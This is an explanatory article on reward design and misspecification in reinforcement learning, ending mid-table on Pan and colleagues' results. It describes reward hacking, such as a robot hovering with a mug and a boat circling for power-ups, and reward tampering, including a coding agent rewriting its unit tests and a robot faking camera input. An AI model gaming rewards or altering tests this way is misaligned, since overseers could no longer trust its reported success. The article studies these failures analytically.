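# Reward misspecification and the need for many reward functions in training generalist reinforcement learning agents

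## How rewards direct a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. Training makes behaviour that led to high rewards more likely, without showing the agent the right action, so the reward function largely determines what the agent learns to do.

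An agent built for one task needs only one reward function, but training a single agent for many tasks has usually required many, and a mistake in any of them can teach the wrong behaviour. Researchers increasingly take rewards from large pretrained models instead of writing each one by hand. They do not yet know whether this solves the problem of specifying what they want or moves the problem into the model.

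### The loop and the return

Training is a loop between the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent, such as a simulated kitchen, a video game, or a real room with a robot arm in it. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint positions, and takes an action. The environment changes in response, and the reward function produces a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on its observations, and is now almost always a neural network. An episode is one run of the loop from a starting state to a stopping point. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favor actions that led to higher rewards.

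"More" here refers to the whole episode. The quantity that counts is the return, the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually weighing less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In this formula, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[G], which is the average return over all the ways an episode might go.

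Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the loop never stops, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return; after 17 steps it contributes 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Without a discount or time limit, a maze robot that receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise gets the same return whether it escapes in a minute or a day, so the reward doesn't encourage it to escape quickly. A common fix is to give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze.

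### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward changes only when the agent achieves the goal. A dense reward also changes along the way, usually according to how close the agent is to the goal. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds for nine simulated robot tasks. For pushing a block to a target, the sparse reward is 1 if the block is within 0.05 units of the target and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is d₀ − d, where d is the block's current distance from the target and d₀ is its distance at the start. For a humanoid that has to stand up, the sparse reward is 1 once its centre of mass passes a height of 0.5 units, and the dense reward is the current height of its centre of mass.

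Reward conventions differ between environments. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a standard test in which a simulated arm carries a block to a target, the sparse reward is −1 at each step until the block is within 5 cm of the target and 0 while it is there. An episode lasts 50 steps by default, so an arm that never gets the block to the target receives a total sparse reward of −50 before discounting. The dense reward is the negative of the distance between the block and the target.

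How often a reward arrives is separate from how it varies. Robot tasks often produce a number at every step. Training for language models commonly produces one number for a whole answer, which may be either a graded score or a pass or fail. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says such infrequent rewards work so well for language models partly because the learning algorithm passes credit for the final number back to earlier steps. It adds that rewards based on human feedback, though infrequent, tend to be informative and accurate.

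### A mug and a shelf

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put a mug on a shelf. The mug starts on a table, 1 metre from its spot on the shelf. The episode lasts at most ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and ends early if the mug is standing on the shelf. The discount factor is 0.9.

Two policies move the arm identically for the first five steps. The robot reaches for the mug, grips it and carries it towards the shelf. After steps 0 to 4, the mug is 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 metres from its spot on the shelf. At step 5, the placing policy sets the mug down on that spot, and the episode ends. The hovering policy keeps the mug in the gripper, 0.2 metres from the spot, until time runs out.

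Under a sparse reward of 1 when the mug is on the shelf and 0 otherwise, placing the mug earns a discounted return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and hovering earns 0. Under a dense reward of 1 − d, the number of metres gained since the start, placing earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and then the rewards stop. Hovering earns the same first five rewards, then 0.8 at each of the five remaining steps.

| Reward rule | Return for placing | Return for hovering |
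|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 when the mug is on the shelf, otherwise 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Dense: 1 − d | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| Dense: 1 − d, with every episode running all ten steps | 3.47 | 2.99 |
| Dense: −d | −3.04 | −3.53 |
| Sparse, plus a shaping term (explained below) | 1.59 | 1.00 |

The dense reward 1 − d gives the robot more reward the nearer the mug is, but the reward stops when the robot finishes the job, because that ends the episode. A robot that never lets go of the mug therefore collects more reward than one that finishes. This is a small case of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designer wanted.

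The constant d₀ and the stopping rule together determine which behaviour is best, so a dense reward is not a problem in itself. With −d as the reward, each step of delay lowers the total reward, so placing the mug is best. Placing it is also best under 1 − d if the episode always runs to the end, because the agent then keeps earning 1.0 per step while the mug stays in place.

A designer can add step-by-step guidance without this risk by choosing a potential φ, a score for each state of the environment, and adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward at each step, where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel in pairs. If the potential counts as zero once the episode is over, only −φ of the starting state remains, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does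 not change. In the mug example, φ = −d adds exactly 1 to both returns. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) applies this method to real robots, where the reward typically indicates only success or failure and so gives little direction to a policy that has yet to succeed.

Dense rewards are useful because a sparse reward provides no learning signal until the first success. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, and ten random movements will hardly ever leave a mug on a shelf. Nearly every episode therefore returns 0, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another.

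Sparse rewards can, however, work better than dense ones. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained simulated arms and hands with both. A standard learning algorithm typically did better with dense rewards on the arm tasks, and often learned nothing with either on the hand tasks. When they added hindsight experience replay, which re-scores an episode as if the state the robot happened to reach had been the goal, sparse rewards did better. They suggested that a return that only separates success from failure is easier for a network to estimate than one built from distances and rotations. They also suggested that a dense reward biases the policy towards heading straight for the target, when it might do better to get a proper grip on the object first.

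*AtomicRL* (2026) found a similar limit on long simulated manipulation tasks. With the paper's own training algorithm, rewarding completed subtasks worked better than rewarding every increment of progress. Dense guidance sped up learning while the success rate was low but later weakened the signal for finishing the task, so the method gradually removes it during training.

### True reward and proxy reward

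Even the sparse mug reward only roughly matches what the robot's owner wants. A rule that checks whether the mug is within 5 cm of its spot would also reward the robot if the mug was lying on its side, or if the arm had swept a plate to the floor before putting the mug there.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this gap. The true reward r* expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. It is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy reward r̂ that approximates it. In the paper's model, a very capable agent adopts the policy with the highest expected r̂, but the value of that policy is the expected r* of its outcomes. If r* is the sparse mug reward and r̂ is the dense reward 1 − d, choosing between the two policies by r̂ selects hovering, which has an expected r* of 0, over placing, which has an expected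 r* of 0.59.

Experimenters cannot write down r* either, so they use a stand-in, such as the simulator's measure of success or a human label. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, for example, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents purely on a vision-language model's output and kept the simulator's reward for evaluation.

A proxy can be a few lines of code. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest counting the unit tests that pass. A proxy can also come from a trained model, and the following kinds matter most here.

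A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Further training, including reinforcement learning, gives it broad abilities in reasoning and using software tools (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images or video together with text. *GoalLadder* (2025) describes this as training on a joint representation of images and text. A VLM can therefore relate a photograph of a kitchen to the sentence "the mug is on the shelf".

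A reward model is any trained model whose output serves as the reward. In one common kind, a network learns to predict which of two behaviours people will choose, and the reward comes from its predictions. Baumli and colleagues built a reward model that takes an observation and a goal in words, and returns 1 if it classifies the goal as achieved and 0 if not.

### From one goal to many

The best-known early successes of reinforcement learning needed no reward model because their tasks already had a score. Baumli and colleagues list the rewards behind these successes: winning or losing a game, changes in a game's score, forward motion, and the negative distance to a desired configuration. The rules of a board game such as Go determine who has won, Atari games already displayed a score, and a simulator of a walking robot already tracks how far the body has moved. Obtaining the reward took almost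 no work, and in a board game the proxy is very nearly the true reward, but tasks in a kitchen have no built-in score.

An agent that performs more than one task also needs an input that specifies which task to do now. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input along with the observation. In *Pick And Place*, the observation is a list of 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block, and the goal is three coordinates for where the block should end up. The same network produces different movements for different coordinates, so one policy can serve every target within reach. The goal can also be an image, or a sentence like the one about the mug.

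A generalist agent is a single agent trained to achieve many different goals, usually in several environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents one that follows language instructions in three-dimensional virtual worlds, including worlds it was not trained in. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) started with a computer-use agent, which operates software such as office programs through screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. They then wrote programs that show a physical environment on a screen, with controls for acting in it. The same agent design, with only these programs changed, won first-, second-, third- and sixth-place prizes across four competitions.

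Zhu writes the training objective for a generalist agent as a single expression:

maximise over π: E over e and g of E[ Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, e ranges over environments, g ranges over goals, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The expression contains one policy, but each goal g has its own reward function r_g. Zhu assumes that r_g is given, and notes in a footnote that designing it is in practice an important engineering problem in itself.

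## Why many goals have meant many reward functions

Someone has to supply every r_g in Zhu's objective before training can start. Baumli and colleagues name this need as a key factor limiting generalist agents. The argument behind the complaint has four premises:

1. A reinforcement learning agent learns only what its reward function rewards.
2. Different goals rank the same behaviour differently.
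3. People have had to write each of those rankings by hand.
4. A generalist agent has thousands of goals.

If all four premises hold, training a generalist agent takes thousands of hand-written reward functions. Each premise is roughly right but has exceptions, and these show where fewer reward functions need to be written by hand.

### What an agent learns from one reward

The first premise needs qualifying, because agents do learn skills that nobody rewarded directly. Under the sparse mug reward, for instance, the robot has to learn to grip the mug to get it to the shelf. But it learns gripping as a step in putting the mug on the shelf. If its owner asks it to hand over the mug instead, nothing in its training connects that request with the grip it already has.

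Suppose the second goal is to put the mug in the sink. An episode that ends with the mug in the sink earns 1 under the sink reward and 0 under the shelf reward, and an episode that ends with it on the shelf earns the reverse. A reward function that ignores the goal gives each episode the same return whichever goal was set, so it cannot rank the sink episode higher for one goal and the shelf episode higher for the other. It could serve both goals only if the same behaviour were best for both, which is not the case here.

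Two rankings can sometimes share the same code, however. The shelf and the sink are both positions, so the same formula rewards either one: −‖x − g‖, the negative distance between the mug's position x and a target g. The designer only changes the target's coordinates. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) calls this parametric variation and gives the example of a robot arm reaching for a puck that can lie anywhere on a table. Opening a window is a different kind of task, because no choice of puck coordinates turns reaching into opening. The work of writing rewards therefore grows with the number of kinds of goal, which is smaller than the number of goals.

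*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) defines generality relative to a set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if it performs acceptably on more tasks in the set, while at least matching B on every other task that B performs acceptably. By this definition, an agent becomes more general only by performing more tasks acceptably. The paper's running example is a virtual assistant that searches the web, buys products, hails cabs and recommends films, and whose list of tasks keeps growing as the world changes. The paper argues that a fixed simulator can teach only what its designers built into it. A fixed list of reward functions likewise can teach an agent only what its designers chose to reward.

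### Fifty rewards for one robot arm

Meta-World, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, has 50 tasks for one simulated arm at a table, such as opening a drawer, closing a door and pushing a coffee mug. The simulator makes rewards easier to design because it supplies the exact position of the gripper and of every relevant object. Yu and colleagues still gave each task a shaped reward, meaning a dense reward that guides the arm through the task, because they wanted existing algorithms to be able to solve each task individually.

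The benchmark has had two sets of rewards, and *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their history. For the first set, V1, the designers wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. It led the arm through six steps: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and descend again. They adapted this reward to each of the other tasks by deleting the steps that task didn't need. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others an agent could maximise the reward without succeeding often.

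For the second set, V2, the designers wrote 50 mostly separate functions. They wanted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn each task within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to be similar in size across tasks and to avoid dictating movements that the task itself didn't require. They turned each condition, such as the gripper being around the object, into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the condition holds. To require two conditions a and b together, they used a formula called the Hamacher product:

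a ⊗ b = ab / (a + b − ab)

When a = 1, the right-hand side reduces to b, so once a condition holds, the reward depends only on what the arm still has to do. When both conditions are at 0.5, the product is 0.33, and improving either one raises the reward. The designers multiplied the result by 10 because PPO seemed to learn better from larger rewards.

If PPO did poorly on a task, the designers added conditions to the task's reward until PPO did well enough. PPO eventually succeeded about 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This is a good result, but the designers needed repeated training runs to fit the rewards to the learning algorithm, which is a lot of work for 50 tasks that all take place at one table.

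A multi-task agent also needs rewards that are comparable in scale across tasks. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward is at most 10. McLean and colleagues trained several multi-task methods on both sets of rewards. The table gives average success rates for three of these methods on ten tasks.

| Method | Success with V1 rewards | Success with V2 rewards |
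|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The tasks are the same in both columns, and only the rewards differ. McLean and colleagues think that V2 works better mainly because these methods train a network to predict future returns, which is easier when all the tasks have rewards on a similar scale. Yu and colleagues had warned that when the scales differ, an algorithm may favour the tasks with the biggest rewards.

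V2 replaced V1 without a documented version change, and researchers kept comparing results across the two. On the ten tasks, Soft Modularization had a published success rate of 71.8% with V1 rewards and MOORE had one of 88.7% with V2 rewards, so MOORE appeared to lead by about 17 percentage points. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with V2 rewards, Soft Modularization did slightly better.

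### Three thousand goals in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build whatever they like. It has no fixed storyline or score to maximise, so anyone who trains an agent in it has to supply the rewards. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks, each described in English, and divides them by whether a program can check the result.

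The 1,581 programmatic tasks cover survival, gathering materials, making tools and combat. Each has a success function that reads the state of the game and returns 0 or 1. The function for "obtain 1 diamond", for instance, only has to check the player's inventory. Fan and colleagues generated the tasks from templates, varying the terrain, quantities and starting equipment. This is another example of parametric variation, and it allowed them to produce many checkable tasks without devising 1,581 separate checks.

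Agents can't always learn from a success check alone, though. Fan and colleagues trained agents on eight programmatic tasks, once with only the success check as the reward and once with a dense reward written by hand. With the check alone, agents milked a cow in 0% of test episodes and hunted one in 0.3%. With the hand-written rewards, they succeeded in 63% and 48%. The check worked better for fighting spiders, where agents succeeded in 48% of episodes, compared with 88% for the hand-written reward. Success rates varied widely between training runs, but the hand-written reward had the higher average on all eight tasks. Even so, Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for only a small part of the suite, because crafting them takes so much effort.

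The other 1,560 tasks are creative, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. They have neither a success check nor a hand-written reward. Fan and colleagues thought up 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from GPT-3, an early large language model. So by 2022 a language model could already produce new goals with almost no human effort, but each new goal still lacked a reward. To provide rewards, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model, MineCLIP, on videos of the game.

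### Why a house is hard to check

Baumli and colleagues point out that an abstract goal, such as building a house, is hard to express in terms of the simulator's underlying state variables. A missing success check is therefore hard to program, even though the simulator stores the type and coordinates of every block, which is in principle enough information to decide whether the blocks form a house.

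A designer might start by requiring an enclosed space with a floor, a roof and a door. A cave with a door across its mouth would pass this test, while a good house with one missing window pane would fail. The designer could then allow a few gaps and require the agent to place the walls itself, but then a sealed box just big enough to stand in would pass. Each repair deals with a case the designer has thought of, while training pushes the agent towards whichever passing structure is easiest to build. One of the creative tasks asks for an "epic modern house" with two floors and a swimming pool. A program can count the floors and might find the pool, but no state variable records whether the house is modern or epic.

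For robots in the real world, a goal can be easy to define but hard to measure. Suppose the goal is to put a mug within 5 cm of a spot on a shelf. A robot in a kitchen isn't given the mug's coordinates, so the reward has to be computed from camera images. This requires software that can find the mug and estimate its distance from the spot, even when the gripper blocks the view. A 6 cm error in that estimate can cause a failure to be rewarded or a success to go unrewarded. Engineers can add sensors or markers for one task in one laboratory, but they can't do so for every object in every home. A person can watch and record whether the robot succeeded, but this takes human time in every episode.

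A hand-written reward rule for a real robot usually already relies on a perception model or human judgement, so taking the whole reward from a model is a smaller change for a real robot than for a simulated one.

### Could one reward be enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known case for relying on a single reward. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximising one reward in a sufficiently rich environment. To minimise hunger, a squirrel needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects might eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

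The main evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned all of them from the one reward, and the same method also worked for chess. If this carries over to richer environments, thousands of reward functions seem unnecessary.

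But the hypothesis is about which abilities an agent acquires, and a generalist also has to use its abilities for whatever goal it receives. The pebble collector may be able to carry a mug across a kitchen, but it has no reason to do so unless that leads to more pebbles. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues themselves distinguish their claim from the older idea that rewards can represent all goals, and they expect different rewards to produce different forms of intelligence. Another of their examples is a kitchen robot whose only goal is cleanliness. Its reward could come from occasional human inspection, so a person would still decide what counts as clean.

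Two of the same authors later accepted, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), that a single reward does not, on the face of it, suit an AI system that people want to steer towards arbitrary goals. They suggested using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network over time.

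This is one reward function in a formal sense. Any collection of rewards r_g can become a single function R by making the goal an input:

R(s, a, g) = r_g(s, a)

If a programmer implements R with a separate branch of code for each goal, the work is the same as before. R saves work only if it gives sensible rewards for goals that nobody wrote a branch for. The distance formula does this for positions. Silver and Sutton hope that a network can do it for goals in general, but they only sketch the idea and offer no experiment. In their proposal, the network would also determine how much an hour of sleep counts against a thousand steps, which is the sort of choice a reward designer used to make.

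### Demonstrations instead of rewards

A robot can also learn without any reward by copying people. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, operators perform a task through the robot while it records what its sensors detect and what the operators do. Training then adjusts the policy to make the operators' actions more likely:

maximise over π: Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, ℓ)

Here aₜ is the operator's action in state sₜ, and ℓ is the instruction in words. To add a goal, operators demonstrate it and attach an instruction, so nobody has to define success.

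Vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply this at scale. A VLA is typically a vision-language model further trained to output robot actions, so it can follow instructions such as "fold the shirt". *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) trained one using tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot. Training on demonstrations has been the most successful way so far to avoid needing many reward functions, and it may be enough for tasks like shelving a mug, which people can easily demonstrate by controlling a robot.

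Imitation has two weaknesses. The first is that small errors add up. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that imitation trains a model to match the expert's action at each step, whereas success depends on hundreds of actions in a row. Suppose a task takes 300 actions, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the robot can't recover from. The policy then completes the task in only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of attempts. This overstates the problem, because real robots recover from many of their mistakes, but it shows how a policy can closely match the expert at every step and still perform poorly.

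Demonstrations also limit what the robot can learn. Amin and colleagues write that an imitating policy can perform no better than its data. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three tasks in which skilled operators using ordinary remote control succeeded at most once in ten attempts: moving a plate of eight small round tomatoes, passing a marker between grippers and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand. The robot therefore had almost no successful demonstrations to copy.

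Song and colleagues got past this limit without using a reward. The operators could easily describe what went wrong, such as the plate tilting too far. A coding agent used a description of each task to write guardrails, which are short programs that alter risky commands before the robot carries them out, and revised them after each round of attempts. Operators then succeeded in 70–90% of attempts, and policies trained on the recordings succeeded in 60–70% with the guardrails still running. However, the method required new rules for each task, although these specified what to avoid instead of what to reward.

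Amin and colleagues went back to using rewards. They let their VLA attempt each task, labelled every episode by its outcome and sometimes took control to correct a mistake. From these data they trained a second network to predict how far the robot was from finishing, which let them estimate whether each action had helped. They then trained the VLA on all the data, with an extra input marking which actions were better than expected. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

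The same training recipe was used for laundry, cardboard boxes and coffee. Unlike Meta-World, it did not need a shaped reward written for each task. Only the judgement of whether an episode had succeeded was specific to the task. For long and delicate tasks, imitation therefore seems to postpone the need for a reward and allow a simpler one, without removing the need.

### Many policies and many rewards

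Training a generalist agent requires teaching it many skills, whether as one policy or several, and specifying what counts as success for each goal. Discussions of such agents often conflate these two needs, but progress on the first doesn't automatically bring progress on the second.

Yu and colleagues had already supplied the rewards in Meta-World. They found that existing algorithms could learn the tasks reasonably well one at a time but struggled to learn even ten together. One reason is that changing the network to improve at one task can undo what the network has learned about another. Better network designs and training methods address this problem, but they all assume that the rewards already exist.

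The creative tasks in Minecraft are the reverse case. A policy that takes sentences as input can accept "build a haunted house" as readily as "obtain 1 diamond", with no change to its design. But reinforcement learning cannot improve the policy's attempts at a haunted house without a way to score them.

Work on generalist agents still concentrates on the first need. Zhu's introduction, from October 2026, is about world models, which learn how an environment behaves and can let an agent practise in simulated episodes. Its only comment on reward design is that a robot's reward might include task success, execution time, energy use or safety. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these for each task, even if the agent practises inside a world model, because simulated episodes must be scored too.

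## What reward misspecification is, and which goals a reward can express

A reward function is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that can change which behaviour is best. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding 1 to every reward is also harmless if all episodes last equally long, but in the mug example it made hovering better than placing. So whether a reward function is misspecified depends on the environment and the stopping rule as well as the formula.

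Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a stricter test, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's preference ordering, even if it only misorders two bad outcomes. This matters because training often stops well short of the best policy. A proxy that correctly gives the highest reward for placing the mug, but gives more reward for smashing it than for leaving it on the table, could still produce a robot that smashes mugs.

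### Bad rewards, bad behaviour and wrong lessons

Misspecification is a fault in the reward function and can exist before training begins, whereas reward hacking is something an agent does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The game's score was a poor proxy for racing well from the start, but the hacking began only when the agent learned to circle for power-ups. A less capable agent trained on the same score might never have found that strategy.

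In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. Suppose the shelf is on the left-hand wall in every training kitchen. A robot that learns to carry mugs to the left-hand wall then earns the same rewards as one that learns to carry them to the shelf. In a kitchen with the shelf on the right, the first robot carries the mug to the wrong wall and earns no reward, so this isn't reward hacking. Because the reward function is already correct, improving it would not help, but training in more varied kitchens would.

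Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing unit tests could rewrite the tests. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. A household robot would tamper with the input if it pointed its camera at a photograph of a mug on a shelf. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise it if the state records what the agent has done.

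Researchers don't always distinguish between these terms. Wang and colleagues, for example, list goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders under them:

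J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Ties are allowed, so two policies may have the same expected return under an unhackable proxy but different expected true returns.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable.

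Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value can also depend on the exact values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (3 versus 2.5), but the proxy gives more reward for the attic and bedroom (2 versus 1).

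These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Under that assumption, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. For example, one policy always cleans just the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, which earns an expected 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The attic policy has the higher proxy return, although the other policy's true return is nearly twice as high.

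Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over this set, two reward functions are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all policies identically. Therefore, no useful proxy can simplify the true reward without some risk of hacking.

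The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point in the space of these visit counts, and each reward function gives a direction in which the expected return rises. On a map, for example, the true return might rise to the north and the proxy return to the north-east. A short step west-north-west would then raise the true return and lower the proxy return, and the reverse step would do the opposite. Such a step exists unless the two directions are the same or one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

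Restricting the policies to those with nearly the best return, or to those that almost always choose the same action in each state, doesn't prevent hacking, because a small change in policy can still raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. A finite set of policies can avoid this problem because its policies are isolated points, and it may contain no two for which switching from one to the other has this effect. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

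The theorem establishes only that a bad step exists, not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if the robot could solve climate change, even though it is unlikely to find that solution while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores the size of a reversal, so one that barely lowers the true return counts as much as a disastrous one.

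*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and proposes one based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. It says a bad result arguably shouldn't count as reward hacking if the proxy was never a reasonable stand-in for the true reward.

The theorem applies both to a reward that a programmer writes and to one that a neural network computes from the state and action. A learned reward can be a more accurate proxy, but it is still hackable unless it ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

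### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who adds hints to a sparse reward can misspecify it. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for every metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away and no discounting. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, but 17 laps earn about 1,020, and the agent can keep circling.

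*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which hints can be added to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. These are the potential-based hints from the mug example, which add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. If the bicycle's potential φ is minus its distance from the goal and γ = 1, the agent earns 60 on the approach and −60 on the retreat, so a lap earns nothing. The original bicycle reward had no penalty for the retreat. No potential can produce such a reward, because each state has only one potential, so the changes around a closed loop must add up to zero.

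Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still find other hints that are harmless there, but has no guarantee that they are harmless in other environments.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for any potential that is zero in terminal states, even one that changes during training. They therefore derive the potential from the judgements of a small vision-language model, whose mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policies are best.

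A badly scaled potential can still make learning difficult. In their set-up, reaching the goal earns 1 and the potential never exceeds 0.9, so the final step, which earns 1 − φ(s), always earns at least 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 5, that step would earn −4. Finishing would still be optimal over the whole episode, but an agent that had not yet learned this would have a strong short-term incentive to avoid the goal.

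Potential-based shaping preserves both the merits and the faults of the original reward. If an agent can earn the sparse reward by leaving a mug on its side, it can still do so after shaping. A model can therefore provide hints without adding a new misspecification, but someone still has to supply a correct test of success.

### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how much damage misspecified rewards do as agents become more capable. They designed nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

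They distinguished three kinds of misspecification. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too lightly. In ontological misspecification, the proxy measures a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. In misspecification of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic on the motorway but not on local streets.

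Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on the reward they had defined as the true one. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Sudden fall |
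| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too lightly | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

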